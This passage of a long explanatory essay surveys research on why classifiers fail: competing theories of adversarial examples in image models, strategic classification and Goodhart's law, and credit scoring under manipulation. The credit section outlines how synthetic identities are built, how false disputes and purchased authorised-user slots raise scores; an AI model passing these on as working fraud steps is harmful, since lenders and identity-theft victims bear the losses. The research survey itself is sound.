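Some of the replies narrowed these claims. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a computed change can also slightly strengthen visible patterns, and found that this leakage alone could produce a little accuracy in the random-label version. Leakage explains the shifted-label version less easily, because the visible patterns there point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so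 fragile patterns explain many attacks but not every possible one.

The result is stronger evidence against an older account by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, which attributed adversarial examples to overfitting that tilts the decision boundary so that it passes close to the data. A quirk of one training set should not help a new network classify photographs from outside that set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reaches the same conclusion on philosophical grounds. It also describes an experiment that casts some doubt on the idea that these patterns mean nothing to people. When people were asked which label a computer would give, they guessed correctly well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

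A pattern that predicts the class well can also be fragile if it is small and consistent. Suppose one pattern averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first predicts the class correctly 84% of the time and the second 98%. If the two are independent, the best linear classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, so the second gets 40 times the weight. Yet a shift of only 0.2 makes the second pattern look as it would in the opposite class. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this and find that training against an attacker has the same effect as treating the fragile pattern as noisier than it is.

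They also show that accuracy and robustness do not always conflict. In a close variant of their example, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile one. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues therefore applies to only some distributions, and nobody can tell from a trained network which kind its training photographs came from.

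### Too few examples

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues offered a more hopeful explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In the setting they analysed, a developer with enough data can get a classifier that is both accurate and robust. One example is enough to learn a classifier that does well on ordinary cases, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input features.

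A model can need more training examples to resist attack than to classify ordinary cases accurately, as a made-up case shows. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. A developer uses the values of a single example from the first class as the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but on a new case the noise largely cancels across the inputs, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.5, an eighth of a standard deviation, against the sign of its weight, the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling, and accuracy drops to about 2%. Under the same attack, accuracy is about 74% if the developer sets the weights by averaging four examples, and above 99.9% with sixteen.

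Like that calculation, the theorem assumes normally distributed inputs. It gives a rate of growth, not the number of photographs a carmaker would need. Salvatore and colleagues see some practical support for it in the success of defences that add many synthetic images to the training set. But a shortage of data alone does not easily explain the result with the mislabelled photographs. If attacks only exploited noise in the fitted weights, a network should not have learned anything about frogs from images altered to look like frogs to another network.

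Both accounts could be partly right. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a robust model has to discard the fragile patterns, so each example holds less usable information and the model should need more examples. Under Schmidt's assumptions, more data closes the gap between clean and robust accuracy, but in the example of Tsipras and colleagues the gap remains however much data the developer collects.

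### What high dimension does by itself

A third group of theorists looked for the cause in geometry, regardless of what the model has learned. Suppose that cases are normally distributed around a centre in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The errors are farthest from the other cases when they all lie beyond one flat boundary. Even then, half of all cases lie within 2.33 units of an error. That figure is the same for any d, but the typical distance between two cases grows as √(2d). At 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 78 units, so half of all cases have an error within about 3% of it.

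Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described a setting in which most inputs lie close to one the classifier gets wrong, even if it rarely makes ordinary errors. A classifier with no ordinary errors would also be perfectly robust in this setting, so developers should pursue accuracy. The example of Tsipras and colleagues leads to the opposite advice, because gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy makes the classifier fragile.

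These arguments require cases to spread out evenly in a great many directions, and photographs don't. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, and almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like anything. By one measure used by Salvatore and colleagues, photographs within a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 directions. In 20 dimensions, the same calculation puts the nearest error at about 37% of the distance between two cases, which is not a small change.

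An attacker can leave the region where photographs lie, so a theorem about errors on natural photographs does little to establish how close the mistakes are. Ilyas and colleagues also object that developers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the same photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong under attack. Geometry may limit robustness, but a limit that applies to every classifier cannot explain why two classifiers for the same images differ so much.

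### Patterns that share the same units

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) examines how a network represents patterns internally. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 patterns without overlap. If only a few patterns appear in any one image, the layer can represent many more by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement known as *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, because activating one pattern makes others seem faintly present.

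On ordinary images the interference is small, and the network can learn to suppress it. But an attacker can make it add up across many patterns. If 99 other patterns each overlap a target pattern by 0.1, and the attacker raises them all by 0.05, each one adds only 0.005 to the target's apparent strength, but together they add about 0.5. The effects add up as they do in the linear calculation for pixels, but across the network's internal patterns, and the attacker can repeat this at each layer.

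Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 known inputs into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often the inputs were zero, since rarer inputs can share units with less error. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged patterns in opposite pairs. In a reverse test, training the networks against attacks reduced the number of patterns per unit, and average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust networks they compared as in the robust ones.

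In ResNet18, a real photograph classifier, Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a network of that size. They took versions trained to withstand attacks of different strengths and fitted each with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that approximates a network's internal activity using a small number of separate patterns. The approximation errors were smaller for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer, multi-step attacks activated 2.8 times as many patterns as clean images did, while single-step attacks activated barely more than clean images.

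The autoencoder result fits both this account and the previous one. If robust training makes a network drop its fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the network has fewer patterns to represent, so its activity should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the mislabelled photographs. They argue that the computed changes activate interfering combinations of mechanisms that the network uses to recognise frogs, which is why another network can learn from those changes. Their explanation is compatible with the earlier finding and adds a mechanism for it.

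Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition might even be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The linear classifiers in this section are evidence against that, because a small change fools them even though they have no internal layer in which patterns could share units. Superposition may still make deep networks easier to fool, but Gorton and Lewis say they cannot yet measure how much of the weakness it accounts for.

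### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence. To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident that it saw, for example, a cat. They then estimated in how many directions the samples varied, mainly with the *participation ratio*,

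(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along D independent directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs in a class. On larger photographs, an ordinary network's classes filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while real classes filled about 20. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap in dimensions *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

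A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, and this is the proposed link to attacks. In a simplified model in which each class is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues also measured 18 real networks. The classes of more robust networks tended to fill fewer dimensions and lie farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had ratios of around 250.

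Both patterns are correlations. Most of the 18 networks had gone through some form of training against attacks, which could have caused the robustness and the smaller dimension separately. The measurements of distance and dimension also partly overlap. Every sample begins as noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change, its samples will be almost as varied as the noise and so have a high dimension. A better test would be to train networks specifically to fill fewer dimensions and then attack them.

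The paper's geometric account improves on the older ones because it can explain differences between networks. The number of pixels and the few directions in which photographs vary are the same for every network, but the size of a network's classes depends on training. Salvatore and colleagues also argue that fragile patterns cannot fully explain the problem, since merely ignoring some patterns would not lead a network to shrink the whole set of images that it accepts. That is a fair objection to treating fragile patterns as a complete theory, but their measurements don't address the 43.7% accuracy in the shifted-label experiment.

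Several of these papers suggest that robust networks process images more like people do. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks follow the visible edges of objects, and a few of the samples from the most robust networks in the 2026 study are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

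The design forces the classifiers' average to 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person picks. Those figures do show that none of the four reliably agreed with people. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't involved in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training evidently removes some, but not all, of the patterns that people don't use.

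### Scores with a few dozen features

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. A credit or parole score might use only 10 to 40 features, and the explanations that depend on high dimension are much weaker with so few. The table repeats two of the calculations above for different numbers of inputs. The second and third columns use the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, and the last uses the geometric argument's evenly spread cases, with a 1% error rate.

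| Number of inputs | How often one weak input is right | Shift that reverses them all, in standard deviations | Distance to an error, as a share of the distance between two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84% | 2.0 | 55% |
| 36 | 69% | 1.0 | 27% |
| 3,072 | 52% | 0.11 | 3% |
| 150,528 | 50.3% | 0.015 | 0.4% |

With 36 features, an attacker would have to move every weak feature by a full standard deviation. Changes that large would be visible in a photograph, but a false entry on a loan form can be large and still look ordinary. In models that score people, a feature is therefore fragile if it is easy to change or misstate, however large the change.

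The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies under those conditions, since its proof works for any number of features. In an invented example, a prisoner's fixed record predicts the outcome correctly 70% of the time, and adding interview answers raises this to 80%. If everyone could make their answers look like those of someone with the opposite outcome, accuracy could be at most 70/30 × 20%, or 47%, which is worse than using the record alone. This bound assumes that the record and the answers are independent once the outcome is known. The bound overstates the harm, because it assumes that low-risk prisoners would give answers that hurt them. If only high-risk prisoners changed their answers, the resulting errors would all be releases that the board would otherwise have refused.

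*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that accurate models often use shortcuts, correlations that hold only under the conditions in which the data arose. Features that cause the outcome stay predictive when those conditions change, but other features may not. For example, low card utilisation predicts repayment less well once many applicants lower theirs just to qualify for a loan. Choosing causal features still isn't enough to stop spoofing. Income helps to cause repayment, but the lender's model receives only the stated income, which may be false.

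The sample-size result matters less for these scores because the extra data needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 6 for 36 inputs and about 55 for a small colour image. Superposition can't occur in a weighted sum or a points table like Burgess's, because neither has internal units for patterns to share, though it could arise in a neural network fitted to loan files. The finding about class size applies loosely, since the invented score approves every combination of features above its threshold, including some no real applicant has had, such as a very high income with dozens of late payments. Consistency checks can catch those combinations, but they can't catch a moderately overstated income and a briefly paid-down card, because thousands of honest applications have similar entries.

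## What happens when people change their behaviour to suit a score

A lender suffers little harm if only a few applicants pay down a card for a few days to qualify for a loan. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 past applicants with low utilisation repaid, compared with 600 of 1,000 with high utilisation. The lender then starts approving only applicants with low utilisation. If a random 500 of the high-utilisation applicants pay down their cards for a week, the low-utilisation group grows to 1,500 people, and 1,200 of them (80%) will repay. If all 1,000 do it, the lender can't tell the two groups apart, and 75% will repay. The old records were accurate, but the gap of 30 percentage points depended on people having no reason to hide a high balance.

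A change in credit utilisation can say very little about whether someone will repay a loan, even when nobody is trying to mislead. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) describes two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One puts it all towards the card debt, while the other pays off $600 and saves the rest. The first gets the higher credit score, although the two are arguably about equally likely to repay a loan.

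### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Central banks ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they began setting money supply targets to control inflation. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

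He meant this as a joke, based on a few observations rather than a theory. His statement describes only a tendency, not how fast or how far a relationship will collapse. Marilyn Strathern's better-known version from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is stronger. In the example above, after half of the high-utilisation group have gamed the measure, utilisation still separates applicants who repay 80% of the time from those who repay 60%. Goodhart's version also covers the people in charge of a target, who may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

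In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model of the economy fitted under one policy cannot show what a new policy would do, however well it fits the past. Such models describe how people decide what to buy, produce and invest. People make these decisions to suit the conditions they expect, and a new policy changes those conditions. Lucas accepted that the models could still make good short-term forecasts.

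One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, a firm that sees the price of its goods rise cannot tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. It therefore produces more whenever prices rise faster than it expected:

output = trend + k × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation averages 2%. A year of 4% inflation raises output 1% above trend, and an economist who studies many such years will find a stable relationship between inflation and output. But if a government keeps inflation at 4% permanently, firms come to expect it and output returns to trend.

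Lucas thought that people's responses to a policy could be predictable if they understood it, because economists could then estimate how behaviour varies with the rule. He thought nobody could forecast responses to a series of unexplained decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must explain their policies to them.

### A game with a published rule

Moritz Hardt and colleagues applied similar reasoning to classifiers in *Strategic Classification* (2016). As Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, restate the definition, the game has two moves:

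1. The institution publishes a decision rule f. It knows how features relate to the true outcome, how common each combination of features is, and what it costs people to change them.
2. Each person, who also knows all this, changes their features from x to whichever z gives the highest value of f(z) − c(x, z), where c is the cost of the change.

In the simplest version, f(z) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. People change their features only if doing so gets them approved and approval is worth the effort and expense. The institution tries to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors after everyone has responded.

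Suppose people with a true score of 600 or more deserve a loan, approval is worth 1, and each added point costs 0.02 without making anyone more likely to repay. Nobody will spend more than approval is worth, so nobody will add more than 50 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more can get a loan.

If the lender raises the threshold to 650, someone with a true score of 599 needs 51 more points, which would cost 1.02, and gives up. Someone with a true score of 600 needs 50 points, which cost 1, and goes ahead, assuming that people do so when the cost equals the gain. The lender now approves exactly the people who deserve loans, and the only people still gaming the score are deserving applicants with true scores below 650. An applicant with a true score of 640 has to spend 0.2 to get a loan, and one with a true score of 600 has to spend 1, the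 full value of the approval.

### What a higher threshold costs

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*. They define it as

E[least cost of getting approved | the person deserves approval],

which is an average over everyone who deserves approval, including those who would pay nothing. The table gives the social burden for four thresholds in the loan example, assuming that the true scores of deserving people are spread evenly from 600 to 800.

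| Threshold | Lowest true score approved | Errors | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | Approves undeserving people from 550 to 599 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 | Approves undeserving people from 575 to 599 | 0.03 |
| 650 | 600 | None | 0.125 |
| 675 | 625 | Refuses deserving people from 600 to 624 | 0.28 |

The last figure includes people who would give up on approval, because it is based on what they would need to do to be approved, whether or not they try.

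Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can only do better than it would with the rule that ignores gaming if the social burden rises. The most accurate threshold has the highest burden of any threshold worth considering, since going beyond it increases both errors and burden. In many cases, they recommend a threshold between these two. For example, an aid agency that uses a classifier after a disaster must avoid wasting supplies on people who game it, but the people most in need may find it very hard to change their features.

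The proof assumes that people can worsen their prospects without effort or expense, and that the effort or expense of improving them depends only on how likely a good outcome looks before and after the change. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) allow some features to be easier to change than others. For instance, a student can take a course to raise a test score but can't change last year's grades.

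Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 real credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who had repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When a lender raises the threshold to protect itself from gaming, creditworthy black borrowers therefore need to gain more points on average than creditworthy white borrowers, and the gap in burden between the two groups grows. The difference in scores comes from data, but the researchers assumed how much money or effort each added point would take, so the study does not show what anyone actually spent.

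### When points cost some people more

The costs may also differ between groups. Suppose each added point costs wealthier applicants 0.02 and poorer applicants 0.04, so poorer applicants can add at most 25 points. With a threshold of 650, the lender still approves the right wealthier applicants but refuses deserving poorer ones with true scores from 600 to 624. With a threshold of 625, the lender approves the right poorer applicants but also approves undeserving wealthier ones with true scores from 575 to 599. At 640, the lender makes both kinds of error.

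Hu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. The institution knows everyone's costs but must apply one rule to both groups, and its best rule wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the disadvantaged one. Hardt and colleagues had shown that an institution could get close to the best possible accuracy when everyone faces equal costs. That result doesn't hold when costs differ, because the same submitted features can come from a deserving poorer applicant or an undeserving wealthier one.

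Subsidising the poorer applicants can make them worse off. Suppose few wealthier applicants have true scores just below 600, so the lender uses the threshold of 625. A subsidy then cuts the poorer applicants' cost to 0.02 per point. Everyone can now add 50 points, so the lender raises the threshold to 650 to avoid all errors. A poorer applicant with a true score of 610 used to pay 0.6 for 15 points and now pays 0.8 for 40. One with a true score of 625 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. Wealthier applicants also lose, and only the lender gains. Hu and colleagues found cases like this in their model, and in many of them everyone, including the institution, would have preferred that nobody could manipulate features.

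Keswani and Celis prove that even with equal approval rates, it can be harder for refused applicants in one group to gain approval than for those in another. A lender might approve half of each group, yet refused applicants could be 20 points short on average in one group and 60 points short in the other. They propose limiting this gap directly when fitting the classifier.

### Whether retraining settles

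Lenders refit their models, and each new model can change the data used for the next. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem *performative prediction* in 2020. Suppose a lender predicts an average loss of θ dollars per loan and charges borrowers enough to cover it. Higher charges cause more defaults, so the actual average loss is 10 + 0.5θ. A lender that starts by predicting no losses will observe a loss of 10. If it then predicts 10, it will observe a loss of 15, and predicting 15 will produce a loss of 17.5. Each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and 20, where the predicted and actual losses are equal.

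If the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the sequence goes 10, 22, 36.4 and keeps rising by larger steps. Retraining settles in this example if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so that a change in the prediction causes a smaller change in the outcome. If the multiplier is 1.2, a lender cannot make retraining settle by collecting more data in each round, because more data only makes the measurement of the latest outcome more precise.

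The multiplier can be negative if people game a feature more when it counts for more. If a lender gives utilisation a large weight, people game it and it predicts less well, so the next model gives it a smaller weight. Gaming then becomes less worthwhile, and the feature predicts better again. In the simple formula, a multiplier of −0.5 gives predictions of 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, which approach about 6.67. A multiplier of −1 makes the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

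Even if retraining settles, the final rule may not be the best one. Suppose that in the original loan example, where every point costs 0.02, true scores are spread evenly and both kinds of error count equally. At a threshold of 600, everyone with a true score from 550 to 600 submits 600. Almost none of them deserve approval, so the lender's next model sets the threshold slightly higher, and applicants raise their scores to match. This continues until the threshold reaches 625. The people who submit 625 then have true scores from 575 to 625, and about half deserve approval, so refusing them would cause as many errors as it prevented.

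A lender that anticipated the response would set the threshold at 650 from the start and make no errors. But retraining imposes a smaller social burden, about 0.03 instead of 0.125 on the assumptions used in the table. Milli and colleagues prove that the thresholds from which neither side would move alone form a range, and that the anticipating lender's threshold is the highest. They see the lower burden as a reason to prefer lower thresholds in that range.

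### How people respond in experiments

These calculations assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested the second assumption on 100 people in the United States. They told participants that an AI system predicted college admissions and showed them a bar chart of the exact weight it gave each feature, such as a résumé or a cover letter. Each participant then advised a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

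When the weights were similar, most people found a best answer (21 of 27 with two features and 14 of 25 with four). When the weights differed, only 5 of 24 did so with two features and 1 of 24 with four. In the hardest version, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview and none on the LinkedIn profile. On average, participants spent about four hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the profile.

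This is good evidence that people make mistakes even when they know the weights, but weaker evidence of how borrowers behave. Participants typically spent about five and a half minutes on the survey, while a real applicant may have months to prepare and much more at stake. The task also involved honest preparation, so it did not measure people's willingness to game a score.

Such mistakes can also hurt the institution. If deserving people with true scores from 600 to 649 don't realise that they need to add points, a lender using a threshold of 650 refuses them all. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this *over-defence*. The opposite error, *under-defence*, occurs when people manipulate their scores more than the institution expected. For example, someone with a true score of 590 who fears refusal might spend 1.2 to add 60 points, and get a loan that a calculating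 person would not have thought worth that much. Lv and colleagues base their model of these responses on known psychological biases, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. They tested it on synthetic and existing datasets, which can show how much such biases would matter but not how common they are among applicants.

Few lenders publish their full rule, so applicants often have to learn it from others. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Because such knowledge spreads slowly, the researchers suggest raising a threshold gradually instead of assuming that applicants will respond perfectly on the first day. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model people who copy similar applicants whom the institution has already accepted. One person's response then depends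 on other people's results, which cannot happen in the original game. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which models repeated adaptation and retraining, reports that classification was harmed less when people relied more on imitation.

Applicants can also ask a chatbot how to improve their scores. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loans and hiring, and had three OpenAI models, which were not given the decision rule, advise them on where to put their effort. On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the responses that the theory predicted. In two settings, advice from GPT-5, the newest of the three, raised scores more than the predicted responses did. This was possible because the theoretical applicants used a simplified estimate of the rule and also weighed higher scores against the effort required. The chatbots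 spread effort more evenly across features than the theory did.

This suggests that keeping the weights secret may protect an institution less than the human experiment alone implies. But the study assumed people would follow the advice exactly, and Xie and colleagues leave the comparison with real human responses to future work. The advice also improved people's simulated qualifications, so the higher scores did not come from gaming alone.

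The theory doesn't apply if people can no longer change the behaviour that a score measures. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) gives criminal history as an example and contrasts it with tax compliance, which people can still change. Parole scores tend to rely on criminal history.

### How an applicant differs from an attacker

An attacker who wants the model to err looks for the change δ that maximises J(θ, x + δ, y), the model's loss on the correct answer y. An applicant maximises f(z) − c(x, z), which does not contain y, because the applicant wants approval whether or not it is the right decision. Applicants who deserve approval can therefore make the model more accurate by changing their features.

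Keswani and Celis give an example from social media, where automated moderation has wrongly suppressed posts by black activists for mentioning race. Some activists change words or post screenshots to get past it. Because the posts were inoffensive, these changes correct the classifier's mistake, but they take the activists time.

The difference also affects how well an institution can defend itself. Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose true scores are 600 or above, and an attacker can move anyone's score by up to 50 points in whichever direction would cause an error. With a threshold of 600, the attacker could get undeserving people with true scores from 550 to 599 approved and deserving people from 600 to 649 refused. Raising the threshold to 650 would stop the wrongful approvals but put every deserving person below 700 at risk. Applicants with the same 50-point limit would only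 raise their own scores, so a threshold of 650 would produce no errors, because everyone with a true score of 600 or above could reach it and nobody below 600 could.

Applicants who never intend to repay are more like attackers. They profit only if the lender makes a mistake, and may value approval at the full amount of the loan. At 0.02 per point, someone who values approval at 5 will raise their score by up to 250 points. A threshold of 650, chosen for people who value approval at 1, would not keep that person out.

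## Credit scoring: false statements, borrowed histories and computed attacks

Loan applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay by spoofing, such as making a false statement on the form, or by gaming, such as briefly paying down a credit card. A score can also go wrong when applicants do neither, because lenders stop checking information the score leaves out. Loan and credit records contain evidence of all three problems. The evidence on attacks computed from a model's behaviour comes from experiments on old loan files rather than from people applying for loans.

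### False income and assets

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders let mortgage borrowers state their income without proving it, an arrangement known in the trade as a "liar's loan". In *Liar's Loan?* (2014), Wei Jiang, Ashlyn Nelson and Edward Vytlacil analysed late payments between 2004 and 2008 on loans from a large national mortgage bank. Borrowers who had supplied few documents fell behind more often than those who had supplied them all, and differences in the recorded features of the loans and borrowers explained little of the gap. The researchers concluded that false income could account for about half of the unexplained part. They inferred this from how the loans performed, because a bank that doesn't check incomes can't know which ones are false.

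Mark Garmaise found a way to detect misreporting without knowing anyone's true finances. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015), he compared how many mortgage applicants reported assets just above and just below round numbers. If everyone were honest, the two groups should be about the same size, but significantly more applicants were just above. Those borrowers were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

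These gaps are surprisingly large, because many of the people just above a round number must be honest. If a third of them had exaggerated and the rest were as reliable as the people just below, the exaggerators would have to be 75 percentage points more likely to fall behind to produce a gap of 25. Either exaggeration was very common near the thresholds or the people who did it were extremely risky. A small false entry is more likely a sign of other problems that the form doesn't show than a risk because of the missing assets, since someone who rounds up to the next threshold may be only slightly short of it. Garmaise's predictions of late payment improved when he took the thresholds into account, though borrowers who learned of this could choose less round numbers.

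Asking for documents makes lying harder, but applicants can forge a payslip or invent a whole person. To create a *synthetic identity*, a fraudster typically combines a real Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. A lender will probably refuse the first application, but the enquiry can start a file at a credit-reporting agency. The fraudster then builds a good payment record, borrows as much as possible and disappears. The score's inputs may all be correct, because the payments were real, so checking them for consistency will find nothing wrong.

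Borrowers can also dispute true entries in their credit records. American law generally gives credit-reporting agencies 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, and they must delete it if they can't verify it. They must also block a debt from the record within four business days of receiving an identity-theft report and the other required proof. These rules protect people whose files contain errors, but a borrower who falsely disputes a default may get it removed, at least for a time. The creditor's own books would still show the default. In the invented loan score, lowering late payments by one standard deviation adds 0.7 to the log-odds, most of what the average applicant needs for approval.

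### Borrowed account histories

A cardholder can add another person to an account as an *authorised user*, who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. Card issuers commonly report the account under both names, so its history appears in the new user's credit file. Suppose someone has had one card for a year and owes $900 of its $1,000 limit. A relative then adds them to an 11-year-old card with a $9,000 limit and no balance. Their utilisation, the share of their total credit limit in use, falls from 90% to 9%, and the average age of their accounts rises from one year to six. The file is accurate, but the applicant still owes $900 and has shown no new ability to repay.

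Some companies sell places on strangers' credit cards to people who want better scores, a practice known as *piggybacking*. Kenneth Brevoort, Robert Avery and Glenn Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied it in *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2013). Using a national sample of credit records, they found that piggybacking could raise scores considerably, especially for people with few accounts or short histories. This is partly because an added card changes the average account age less when someone already has many accounts. If someone has ten accounts with an average age of eight years, an 11-year-old card adds only about three months to the average. The study doesn't show how many people buy the service.

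Lenders can't solve the problem by ignoring every authorised user. Many authorised users do use the card, and a parent who shares an account may also help with a missed payment. American rules also require lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts that spouses share. In 2007 FICO said it would drop authorised-user accounts from its next score, but a year later it decided to keep them and try to detect the purchased ones. That is difficult because the account data may look the same whether the cardholder is the applicant's mother or a stranger who was paid.

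### When lenders stop checking

A model that predicts loan defaults can fail even if every applicant is honest. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same deposit, but 20 of them are likely to lose their jobs. Half of those 20 will default, compared with 5% of the other 80. A lender that interviews applicants turns the 20 away, so its records show a default rate of 5% for people with that score and deposit. If it stops interviewing and lends to all 100, 14% will default. A model fitted to the old records will still predict 5%.

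Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that something like this happened to American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders were increasingly selling these loans to investors, through a process called *securitisation*. A lender that keeps a loan bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out what the credit score doesn't show, such as job security and upcoming expenses (University of Michigan, *Subprime mortgage crisis*). Investors can't verify a loan officer's impressions, so they pay according to the credit score and other figures in the file. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore gains nothing by paying for an interview.

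The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold in this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. An earlier draft of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) describes fitting a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and using it to predict defaults on later ones. Its features were the borrower's credit score, the interest rate, the loan type, any penalty for early repayment, the level of documentation and the *loan-to-value ratio* (the loan as a share of the home's value). The model counted only defaults within two years.

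The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and its errors grew. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default, and 13.9% did. Yet borrowers' average credit score, one of the model's main measures, rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so borrowers seemed to be improving. The table shows how many percentage points too low the predictions were for the last two years, when falling house prices also caused defaults.

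| Year of the loans | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model that also knew later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting helped, but the model still lagged behind. In the last column, the model is given the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the next two years, which no lender knew at the time. This leaves 59% of the refitted model's error for 2005 and 40% for 2006. House prices can't explain the errors on loans made before 2005, because the national index had not yet fallen over any two-year period those loans covered.

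The model's worst errors were on borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. From 2003 onwards, it also did worse on loans with little documentation than on fully documented ones. These are the cases where an interview or a check of the facts should matter most. As a control, Rajan and colleagues used the same method to predict defaults on loans with little documentation made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had grown much, and the average error was close to zero.

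Interest rates provide separate evidence that lenders had stopped using what they knew about individuals. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, and did so faster at low scores. If lenders had just accepted riskier borrowers because money was cheap, they should still have charged them more, and rates at a given score should have spread out.

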